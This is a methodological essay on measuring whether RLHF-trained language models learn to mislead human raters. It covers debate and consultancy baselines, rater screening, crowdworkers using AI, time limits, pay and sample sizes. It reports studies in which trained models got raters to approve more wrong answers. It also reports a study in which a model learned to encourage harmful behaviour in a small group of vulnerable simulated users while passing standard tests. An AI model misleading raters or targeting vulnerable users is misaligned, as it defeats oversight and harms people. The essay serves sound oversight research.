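In both groups, participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. One participant found no information against the model's answer and concluded that it must be right. Another leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

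If people start with well-calibrated beliefs and weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average after research, because informative research tends to count against false claims. Some gain in confidence is still reasonable when a search finds nothing against an answer. But participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, which points to a fault in how they searched or weighed evidence, unless they began with too little trust in the model. Their research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

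Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second wave, when they earned $15 for each right answer on top of their basic pay. In the first wave, which had no bonus, people with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it (0.72 versus 0.74). This difference disappeared in the second wave, but the instructions had also changed and the group was smaller.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any model answers and also averaged 0.73. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.04 for people who saw the answers but got no guidance. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the answers may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the experimenters had not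 assigned them at random.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Participants in the main experiment saw the model's conclusion before they began to search. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether hiding the conclusion helps. They asked people from Prolific to check facts in sentences written by Gemini. A separate AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and a tenth worked without help.

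The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

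As participants gained experience, their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. The quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Participants in a long study may therefore stop being non-experts.

### Choosing the baseline

A study that tests a new way of helping people judge a model needs a simple baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser, called the consultant, argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* both used consultancy as the baseline for debates between two advisers. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

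Assigning the consultant the right answer on half the questions and a wrong answer on the other half gives equal statistical power for both cases. With 48 questions, there are 24 of each. If the consultant chose its own side instead, a model that is right 75% of the time would argue for a wrong answer on only 12 questions, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do so on about five.

When a consultant is assigned an answer to argue for, judges have no reason to defer to it, since always agreeing would score 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it considers best, so judges who know that it is usually right are tempted to trust it, as they would be in ordinary use. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy for this reason.

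The choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. If the consultant argues for the right option on a share m of two-option questions, and judges accept a share H of right answers and F of wrong ones, then

accuracy = mH + (1 − m)(1 − F)

Here are two invented conditions, one with only a consultant and one with an added aid that makes judges more sceptical:

| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy, assigned consultant (m = 50%) | Accuracy, open consultancy (m = 75%) |
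|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant only | 95% | 85% | 55% | 75% |
| Consultant and aid | 80% | 50% | 65% | 72.5% |

The aid appears to raise accuracy by ten points with an assigned consultant and to lower it slightly in open consultancy, even though the judges behave the same way in both. In practice, judges would probably also behave differently if they knew how the consultant's side was chosen. A study should therefore report H and F as well as accuracy.

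*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with weak language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task. When the stronger models chose their own side, debate had no consistent overall advantage, according to Recchia and colleagues. Judges did better with debate where the stronger model was wrong and worse where it was right. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any method beat open consultancy.

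### From susceptibility to exploitation

Like tests with planted errors, these experiments measure how susceptible people are, not whether training taught a model to exploit that susceptibility. Bowman and colleagues tested an assistant trained with RLHF but not a version from before that training, so the assistant's mistakes may all have been ordinary errors. An assigned consultant argues for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, which is intended sophistry.

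To measure exploitation, researchers need to add a model trained on the approval of people like the participants, and compare it with the same model before that training. Fabien Roger's original 2024 definition of open consultancy included such training. The consultant chose a side and argued for it, and its reward was the probability the judge assigned to its answer. Recchia and colleagues used a weaker form without this training, and acknowledge that Roger's version would be harder to beat.

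Blinded participants would judge saved answers from both versions. If researchers choose 36 questions that both versions answered correctly and 12 that both got wrong, they can truthfully tell participants that each version got 75% of the questions right, so different expectations can't explain the result. If participants accept more wrong answers from the trained version than from the other, without a matching increase in the right answers they accept, that would be evidence of exploitation.

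### When experts no longer outperform the model

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts are becoming harder to find. Yin and colleagues note that models already surpass experts in some areas, while human experts specialise ever more narrowly. Experts far outperformed Bowman and colleagues' model on exam questions like those in MMLU, but they are unlikely to far outperform a frontier model from 2026 on such questions.

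Experts can still outperform models on some kinds of work, as people did on some of Epoch AI's research tasks in November 2026. Averages can hide such cases. Jain and colleagues' assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences, well above the accuracy of people who worked without help. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Researchers should therefore test whether experts outperform the model on the questions they plan to use.

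Experts can also have an advantage by knowing something the model does not. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, where users know roughly what they want but can't fully specify it or verify the result. It keeps the expert out of generation and has them judge how closely the output matches the user's intent. An expert who knows this intent could recognise a mismatch even if the model writes better code.

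Cotra argues that methods developed while experts still outperform models may keep working afterwards. If the same tools help people at several skill levels, in several fields and without expert input, there is no particular reason for them to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best expert. The MMLU transcripts suggest one possible reason, which is that a method may work only because people know things the model doesn't. Researchers can check for this by testing the method on questions participants can't answer alone, and with increasingly capable models.

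### Weaker models in place of non-experts

Some researchers replace the non-experts with a weak language model, which can reduce weeks of work to hours. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study in which a weak model stands in for people and a strong one for a future system that is much more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score under weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

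If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model could reach 90% but scores 80% with weak supervision, the PGR is 0.67. PGR measures how much of the strong model's ability the supervision brought out, but not how often the strong model's wrong answers would convince a person.

Weak models are also imperfect substitutes for human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges outperformed model judges in every condition, so results from model judges may make people look easier to mislead than they are. Such results may also make people look harder to mislead, because human raters get tired and rush, while model judges don't. Training on a weak judge's approval, like training on a reward model's scores, may produce tricks that don't work on people. Weak models are therefore useful for trying out instructions and question sets, but measuring the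 exploitation of human raters still requires people.

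## Recruiting and screening raters

Some people are much easier to mislead than others, so a study's false positive rate depends partly on who the raters are. Researchers choose where to advertise and which applicants to reject after testing them, and some raters quit. Each of these can make exploitation look larger or smaller than it would be among the raters a developer uses.

### Where raters come from

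Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. The platforms they used most were Prolific (53%) and Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk (47%), an older marketplace for small online tasks. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that panels with their own members gave better data than marketplaces that pool people from many suppliers. Prolific had a financial stake in this result because it funded the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

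Careless raters approve many wrong outputs from any model. They raise the false positive rate both before and after training, which can hide a change between the two.

Freelance sites let researchers ask for particular experience. Wen and colleagues required native English speakers who were used to reading and answering questions, and most of their Upwork hires described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Such people probably catch more errors than the average crowdworker. A study that uses them, or professionals in the subject, will tend to understate the false positive rate if the developer's own raters know less, and a study that uses crowdworkers will tend to overstate it if the developer hires specialists.

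Students are easy to supervise, but supervision changes how people work. In an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, never saw participants browse other websites during the survey, though online participants often did. Supervised raters may therefore judge more carefully than people who rate at home.

### Screening, removal and dropout

Wen and colleagues had each new rater judge ten outputs as practice. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35 of 45 raters for the reading task. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 after removing people who were careless or submitted answers that read like ChatGPT's.

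To see what such removals do, suppose there are ten raters. Four are careful and approve 20% of wrong outputs before training and 30% after. Another four are average and approve 40% before and 70% after. The last two approve 95% both times.

| Raters kept | False positive rate before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43% | 59% | +16 points |
| Without the two who approve nearly everything | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
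| Only the four careful raters | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Removing raters who disagree with the answer key lowers the false positive rate every time, but it can raise or lower the measured effect of training. People who approve nearly everything can hardly get worse, so removing them makes the effect look larger. A stricter test also removes the average raters, whose false positive rates rose most after training, and halves the effect.

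A study may screen out the kind of raters a developer kept. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did not improve when they excluded workers who agreed less with the researchers.

A test with only ten practice outputs is also imprecise. If the pass mark is six right, someone guessing on yes-or-no verdicts passes 38% of the time, and someone who is right 70% of the time fails 15% of the time. If the practice outputs all come from the starting model, the test selects people who are good at catching that model's errors, which lowers the rate before training more than the rate after it and exaggerates exploitation. Using only the trained model's outputs has the opposite effect. A fair test uses equal numbers of outputs from both models, on questions that don't appear in the main study.

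Researchers should not remove raters for poor accuracy in the main study. Suppose every rater has a 40% chance of approving each wrong output and judges ten of them. About one rater in six will approve six or more by chance. If researchers drop these raters as inaccurate, the measured rate falls to about 35%, even though all the raters were equally accurate. Where the answer key is wrong, this rule also counts correct judgments as errors.

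Dropout is harder to control. If pay depends on accuracy, weak raters earn less and may quit first, which lowers the false positive rate as the study goes on. Careful raters may quit instead if proper checking takes longer than the pay justifies, and the rate then rises. Showing each rater both models' outputs in random order spreads either effect over both models. This protection is lost when each rater sees only one model, because the trained model's outputs may discourage different kinds of people than the other model's do. Researchers can check for this by comparing the early verdicts of raters who left and raters who stayed.

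### Raters who secretly use AI

If a rater pastes an output into a chatbot and reports its verdict, the study measures how easily the chatbot is fooled. The false positive rate will be too low if the chatbot catches errors that people miss, and too high if it accepts wrong answers that people would question.

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open question. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk, although all had approval ratings above 98%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate on Prolific, about 9%, using keystroke records from 928 participants between May and July 2025, despite measures to deter cheating.

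These records miss people who retype a chatbot's answer, and neither study could confirm who had used AI. Self-reported use can be higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that participants say they routinely use language models for study tasks, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using them for open-ended questions.

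Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. The comparison of ten platforms detected them in 11 to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and most of them resembled old-fashioned scripts more than AI agents. The comparison used a detection tool that belongs to Prolific, and a critic told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings without access to the tool.

Accuracy tests don't reliably remove AI users. The suspected cheats in the keystroke study outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so an accuracy test would have kept them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. But 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, so their low pass rate may reflect the platform more than AI use. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*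 (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that measures AI use and performance together and is due to end on 31 December 2026.

#### Detection

Unusually fast answers are a popular but doubtful sign that a rater used AI. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had relied on this sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other people, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though this difference could be due to chance.

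Copying and pasting is better evidence of AI use, if researchers check what people copied and pasted. Almost a third of responses in Xu and Malkin's main conditions involved copying or pasting, often for innocent reasons. Open questions with an obvious answer can also help. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

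If copy and paste is blocked, raters may still use AI or may give poor answers instead. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, 29.4% of participants gave one-word or irrelevant answers to open questions, and at least 27.5% may still have used AI. Wen and colleagues prevented raters from copying code in a programming task, but a rater could get around this with a screenshot. It is also easy to ask raters politely not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants, none met their criteria for suspected AI use, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary survey, a difference too small to rule out chance.

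Keystroke records need typed text, so raters should write a short reason for each verdict. For verdicts given only by a click, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing raters with one another. Researchers first ask an AI model for its own verdicts and group the outputs by its answer. Within each group, a rater's score is

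agreement with another rater on the same output − agreement with that rater on different outputs

Suppose the AI model calls 40 outputs correct, and two honest raters each approve 30 of them. The raters agree on 85% of the outputs. Their verdicts on different outputs match 62.5% of the time, so the score is 0.85 − 0.625 = 0.225. A rater who copies the AI approves all 40 and matches an honest rater 75% of the time, whether the outputs are the same or different, so the copier scores 0.

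The method can catch people who copy or answer at random, but it can't detect every way of mixing an AI's verdict with one's own. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated cheats. It has another drawback in studies of exploitation, because a rater who honestly believes every persuasive answer also approves all 40 outputs and scores 0. Removing all low scorers would therefore remove the people whom the model fools most.

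The same caution applies to commercial checks. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written answers. If 2% of raters used AI and the check caught 80% of them, more than a quarter of the raters it flagged would not have used AI. Researchers should report results with and without the flagged raters.

### Raters who took no part in training

OpenAI selected the raters for InstructGPT by testing how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they could judge. OpenAI used approximate pass marks of 75% agreement and a score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively. Selecting for agreement makes ratings more consistent with what researchers want, but may also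 favour people who share the researchers' blind spots.

OpenAI then hired a held-out group of raters from the same suppliers, without a screening test, and did not use their judgements for training. Like the screened raters, they strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, so screening had not produced a more uniform group. In another test, OpenAI split its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of the group left out than those of the raters they were trained on.

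The small gap suggests that the reward models learned mostly what raters had in common, which could include a weakness such as trust in a confident tone.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) illustrates the danger of testing a model only on the people who trained it. Its summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters from the company that had supplied the training judgements preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspected that raters were mainly checking whether text had been copied, which is quick. The copied summaries were usually accurate, but the raters' habit rewarded copying, which the researchers did not want. The paper calls such an evaluation "perilous" because it can't separate real quality from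 quirks of the rating process.

If reference labels are available, a held-out group of raters can help separate exploitation of the training raters' particular habits from exploitation of weaknesses that other raters share. Suppose researchers randomly split one pool of raters and use only half of them for training. If the false positive rate then rises by 20 points among the training raters and by 5 points among the others, about 15 points reflect habits of the training group and 5 reflect weaknesses that both groups share. If it rises by 20 points in both groups, the whole pool shares the weakness. Adding a group from another source can show whether raters outside the pool share it too. All groups need the same screening, because a difference in skill could otherwise look like a difference in exploitation.

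The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task were in effect a held-out group, because both reward models were based on other people's judgements. The rise in these raters' false positive rate therefore points to weaknesses that many people share. The programming result is less general. Wen and colleagues designed that reward after a pilot study of how their own raters tested code, so the model may have exploited a habit particular to those raters.

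### When only a few people are vulnerable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on positive and negative ratings entirely from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in the fourth.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a vulnerable minority rewarded encouragement. Each message came with a background description containing hints that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when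 their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

An average over raters would also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose that training raises the false positive rate from 30% to 90% for 2% of people and leaves it at 30% for the rest. The average rises only to 31.2%. A random sample of 35 raters has a 49% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable 2%, and a screening test that removes people for blind agreement would probably exclude any who applied.

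The experiment shows that training can produce targeting when feedback contains this pattern, but it doesn't measure how many real people respond this way, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave. Paid raters are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output. It can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, since their messages can reveal who they are.

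To test for targeting, researchers can give the model the same question with different user descriptions and have experts compare the answers. They can also recruit extra people from groups they expect to be vulnerable, report those groups' results separately, and weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall figure. As with checkpoints, they should choose the groups before seeing the results.

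Each rater's results are useful even when a model can't target individuals, because a similar rise in most raters' error rates means something different from a huge rise in two raters' error rates. But individual results are noisy, and a rater who judges ten wrong outputs from each model can easily appear 20 percentage points worse on one model by luck. Even if training had no effect, about half of the raters would show some rise. Researchers can randomly split each rater's outputs in half and check whether the same raters show a large rise in both halves. If they don't, the differences between raters are probably noise.

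### What to publish about raters

Developers now disclose little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI described the hiring, screening and demographics of InstructGPT's raters but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Without such details, nobody outside can tell whether a study's raters resemble those a model learned from. A study should publish:

- the advertisement, the recruitment source, the dates and the entry requirements
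- the number of people who applied, passed the test, started, quit and remained in the analysis, with reasons for each removal
- the screening questions and pass mark, and which model wrote the practice outputs
- raters' relevant experience, first language and other characteristics that might affect their judgement, in groups broad enough to protect their identity
- whether any of them supplied training data, or helped researchers to design the reward
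- the rules on AI use, the checks for it and the number of people flagged
- the false positive rate before and after training for each planned subgroup, both with and without the raters whom researchers removed
- every verdict with an anonymous rater number, so that others can apply different exclusion rules

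## Setting time limits and working conditions

Even a well-chosen rater may miss an error in three minutes that they would catch in ten. A laboratory result therefore applies to commercial rating work only if the two settings have the same time limits and other working conditions, or if the differences have little effect on which errors raters catch.

### Minutes per item

Companies publish little about how much time they give raters. The Nation (2025) reported that the number of contractors on Google's projects is not public, and GlobalLogic, whose raters help with work on Google's assistant Gemini, declined to comment. Most of the evidence comes from workers and from research teams that pay for ratings.

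AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and its partner organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the survey may over-represent dissatisfied workers, and some respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of judging chatbots. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays an older Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response.

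Other commercial work is slow. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer who worked for the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions to ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers called the developer only "the client", so the writer never learned whose model she was training.

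In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to judge how helpful or harmless a response was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), comparing two long answers to a hard question about a document took about seven minutes. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encourage spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of full research reports and flag any comparison made in under three minutes to be redone.

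| Work | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Everyday responses, *PERSONAJUDGE* | About 1 minute taken |
| Bard's responses, Popular Science | Sometimes as little as 3 minutes allowed |
| Answers about a story, Wen and colleagues | 3-minute limit |
| Questions about a story, Bowman and colleagues | 5-minute limit |
| Fact-checking for Google, AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 5-minute target |
| Pairs of long answers, CH-Wang and colleagues | About 7 minutes taken |
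| Programs, Wen and colleagues | 10-minute limit |
| Expert questions, Recchia and colleagues | About 20 minutes of research |

The laboratory limits fall within the range of commercial practice, but minutes alone are a poor basis for comparison. The stories in the reading tasks take about 15 minutes to read, so someone can read only a fifth of the text in three minutes and a third in five. Someone with three minutes for a one-paragraph reply can read it several times. Researchers should therefore also report the limit as a share of the time needed to read all the relevant text.

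### Tools, instructions and review

The best-documented commercial conditions are those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public set of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected through two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated. The table compares these conditions and the union survey with the best-known laboratory study.

| Condition | Wen and colleagues | Commercial work |
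|---|---|---|
| Sources and tools | Raters had the story, or could run the program | NVIDIA's raters could search the internet but not use language models |
| Question | Is this output correct? | NVIDIA's raters said which of two outputs was better |
| Workload | About 150 hours in total, shared by 45 raters | Median of 29 paid hours a week in the union survey |
| Pay | Per verdict, with more for correct ones | Median of $15 an hour in the union survey |
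| Several raters per item | Error rates describe individual verdicts | NVIDIA combined three to five ratings |

The question raters are asked affects what they pay attention to. NVIDIA's guidelines told people comparing code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters gave their own opinion instead of following a marking scheme. A rater who weighs several things probably finds fewer errors than one who looks only for errors, so a laboratory study that asks only about correctness may understate how often commercial raters miss errors.

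Instructions can also make feedback easier to exploit. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe a policy change at Google in late 2024. Raters had previously passed specialised answers to someone else if they lacked the expertise to judge them, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Errors in the parts they didn't understand would then not lower the model's rating.

Commercial raters can sometimes avoid a difficult item. A third of respondents to the union survey said that short time targets frequently led them to skip tasks or pass them on. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who felt able to judge, rightly or wrongly. A laboratory can reproduce this with a "skip" button and report how often raters use it for each version of the model.

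The interface affects how tired raters get. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people each compared about 750 pairs of images per two-week batch. Showing six criteria at once tired them, and cutting the number to three improved their engagement. Asking for more detail doesn't necessarily take much longer. CH-Wang and colleagues found that raters took 455 seconds per pair when they marked good and bad passages and gave reasons, compared with 419 when they only chose between the two, although this timing comes from only four raters and may not hold for short answers. A study of exploitation could use such marks to see whether raters found the real error.

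Feedback is scarce in commercial work. In the union survey, 86% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear, and some said they never learned why an employer had rejected their work. Laboratory participants who see the right answer after each item can learn which tricks to distrust, so a study meant to represent commercial work should withhold the answers until the end.

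Adding raters doesn't always help. If five raters judge an output independently and each has a 70% chance of catching its error, a majority will catch it 84% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time. Majority voting therefore strengthens the reward for errors that most people miss. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, which usually discards a lone rater who noticed what the others missed and helps explain the high agreement among the remaining ratings. Researchers who know how a developer combines ratings should apply the same rule to their own and report the false positive rate with and without it.

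### What a time limit stands in for

Researchers worry most about tasks that no rater could check in any amount of time. Such tasks have no reference labels, so researchers instead use tasks that people can check and give raters too little time to check them.

There is a good case for this approach because the answer key shows exactly which verdicts are wrong, ordinary raters can take part, and many real raters are in a hurry anyway. Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier studies and considered them reasonable, but did not test others. Raters used nearly all the time they had, so the limits constrained them.

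The objection is that people who are hurried fail differently from people who are out of their depth. A hurried reader leaves most of the story unread and relies on tone, length or a quotation that looks genuine. More time would fix many of these mistakes. A careful person answering a hard question reads everything and searches for evidence, but misunderstands it. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues had about 20 minutes per question and still became more confident in wrong answers. A model that learned to exploit haste might not mislead careful people facing hard questions, while one that learned to exploit ignorance might mislead both groups.

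The training ratings may also come from people under different time pressure. One of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on judgments from people with no time limit. The other was trained on judgments from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who, Wen and colleagues note, often spend very little time, perhaps a minute. The false positive rate among raters given three minutes rose by a similar amount with either reward model. The trained models may therefore not have relied on a weakness found only in hurried judges. The evidence is weak, because the two reward models differed in other ways and neither had access to the story.

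### Varying the limit at random

An experiment can test how much of an effect depends on time pressure. Researchers randomly assign a time limit, such as 3, 10 or 30 minutes, to each judgement of outputs from before and after training. Raters learn the limit before they begin so that they can plan. The following invented example uses two limits and gives false positive rates, as percentages, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

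| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 40% | 64% | +24 points |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 31% | +6 points |

The difference of differences is

(64 − 40) − (31 − 25) = 18 points

Extra time removes three-quarters of the effect, which suggests that the trained model mostly exploits raters' haste. If the rates at 15 minutes had been 25% and 49%, raters would have caught more errors from both versions, but the effect of training would have been as large as before, making the difference of differences zero. That result would support using short limits as a stand-in for harder tasks.

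This calculation combines four rates, so it is less certain than any of them. If each rate has an independent standard error of four points, the difference of differences has a standard error of eight points. The effect can also appear to shrink because it is measured in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 10% looks much smaller than a rise from 40% to 58%, but both roughly double the odds that a rater approves a wrong answer. Researchers should check whether the effect also shrinks in log-odds, as it does in the table, and whether approval of right answers changes with time.

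The analysis should compare raters by the time limit they were assigned, not by the minutes they used. People spend longer on items they find confusing, so slower judgements may be less accurate even if extra time helps. Raters also need a reason to use a longer limit. If the pay per item stays the same, many will finish in three minutes whatever their limit, and it will wrongly look as though extra time makes no difference.

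A study needs at least three time limits to show whether the effect keeps shrinking as raters get more time or levels off above zero. The effect that remains at the longest limit is the best available estimate for careful raters on hard tasks. One condition should match the target time, tools and pay of the developer's own raters, as far as they are known.

### Why direction may transfer when levels do not

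Commercial raters who are more tired than laboratory raters may approve more of everything. Suppose their signal detection criterion falls by 0.4 and nothing else changes. The laboratory approval rates of 40% before training and 64% after it would become about 56% and 78%. Both rates differ from those in the laboratory, but approval still rises by more than 20 points after training because tiredness affects judgements of both versions.

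Changing the working conditions can reverse the direction of the measured effect if the new conditions help raters much more with one version of the model than with the other. Suppose that the trained model supports its wrong answers with invented quotations, which raters can check if they have time, while the starting model's errors are matters of interpretation. Raters with three minutes might approve 60% of the trained model's wrong answers and 45% of the starting model's. With 15 minutes and a search box, they might approve 20% and 30%. Training would then have made the model more misleading under the three-minute limit but less misleading when raters had more time and could search. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval of wrong answers rose after training on both tasks, which is some evidence that the direction is robust, but the experiment did not vary the time limit within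 either task.

### Pay and incentives

Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December 2026, advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The supplier in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* set rates of $28 to $90 according to country and education. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers hired through a data company typically received $100 to $150 and could spread the work over several sessions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe how Scale AI decides what to pay but give no amounts. Wen and colleagues paid their reading raters $1.50 or $3 per verdict, or between $30 and $60 an hour at three minutes per verdict.

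#### Piece rates and deadlines

A fixed payment per item rewards speed. At $1.25 per item, a rater who takes five minutes earns $15 an hour, one who takes ten earns $7.50, and one who approves after a glance can earn far more. Hourly pay can also reward speed if the employer counts only the target time. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were paid for five minutes on a task with a five-minute target, even if it took ten. Another described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing, which gives a rater good reason to submit a guess just before the deadline. Researchers can also randomly assign raters to piece rates or hourly pay to see whether training has a larger effect when checking costs the rater money.

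#### Bonuses for correct verdicts

A bonus for each correct verdict encourages raters to check answers, though it can't give them knowledge they lack. Such bonuses are hard to reproduce in commercial work, where employers often don't know the right answer. If an employer rewards agreement with other raters instead, a rater who spots an error that most people miss may earn more by staying silent. A laboratory that pays for correctness may therefore underestimate error rates in commercial work.

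#### Paying for stated confidence

Some schemes distort the confidence that raters report. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one if the rater claimed certainty, $4 and $2 if the rater claimed 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". If p is the probability that the rater's preferred verdict is right, the average payments are

certain: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

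75% confident: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

unsure: 2

Claiming certainty pays best whenever the rater's estimate of the probability that the verdict is correct, p, is above one-sixth. Since p is at least one-half for whichever verdict the rater prefers, claiming certainty always pays best. Even so, raters mostly gave 75% confidence to the wrong programs they newly approved after the model's training, so they were not guided by money alone. Wen and colleagues suggest that the raters knew how hard the problems were.

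Under a proper scoring rule, people earn most on average by stating what they believe. One with the same highest and lowest payments is

payment = 9 − 8(1 − s)²

where s is the probability that the rater gave to the verdict that proved correct. A 75% claim now earns $8.50 if right and $4.50 if wrong, and "unsure" earns $7. Someone who is 60% sure averages $5.80 by claiming certainty, $6.90 by claiming 75% and $7 by choosing "unsure", the option closest to the truth.

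Rewarding honest confidence reports weakens the incentive to check the program, because a rater who never looks at it can collect $7. Finding out the answer adds only $2, whereas under the original scheme it adds $4 for someone who would otherwise guess and claim certainty. Researchers who need verdicts more than precise confidence can pay only for correct verdicts and ask about confidence separately, as Wen and colleagues did for the reading task.

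## Deciding how many raters and items are needed

A study with suitable raters and realistic conditions can still miss exploitation if it collects too few verdicts. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power at a 5% significance level. At that significance level, a study would report an effect 5% of the time when training had none.

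### A worked calculation

Suppose that raters approve 41% of a model's wrong outputs before training and 65% after it, as in the reading task of Wen and colleagues. The number of wrong outputs needed from each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

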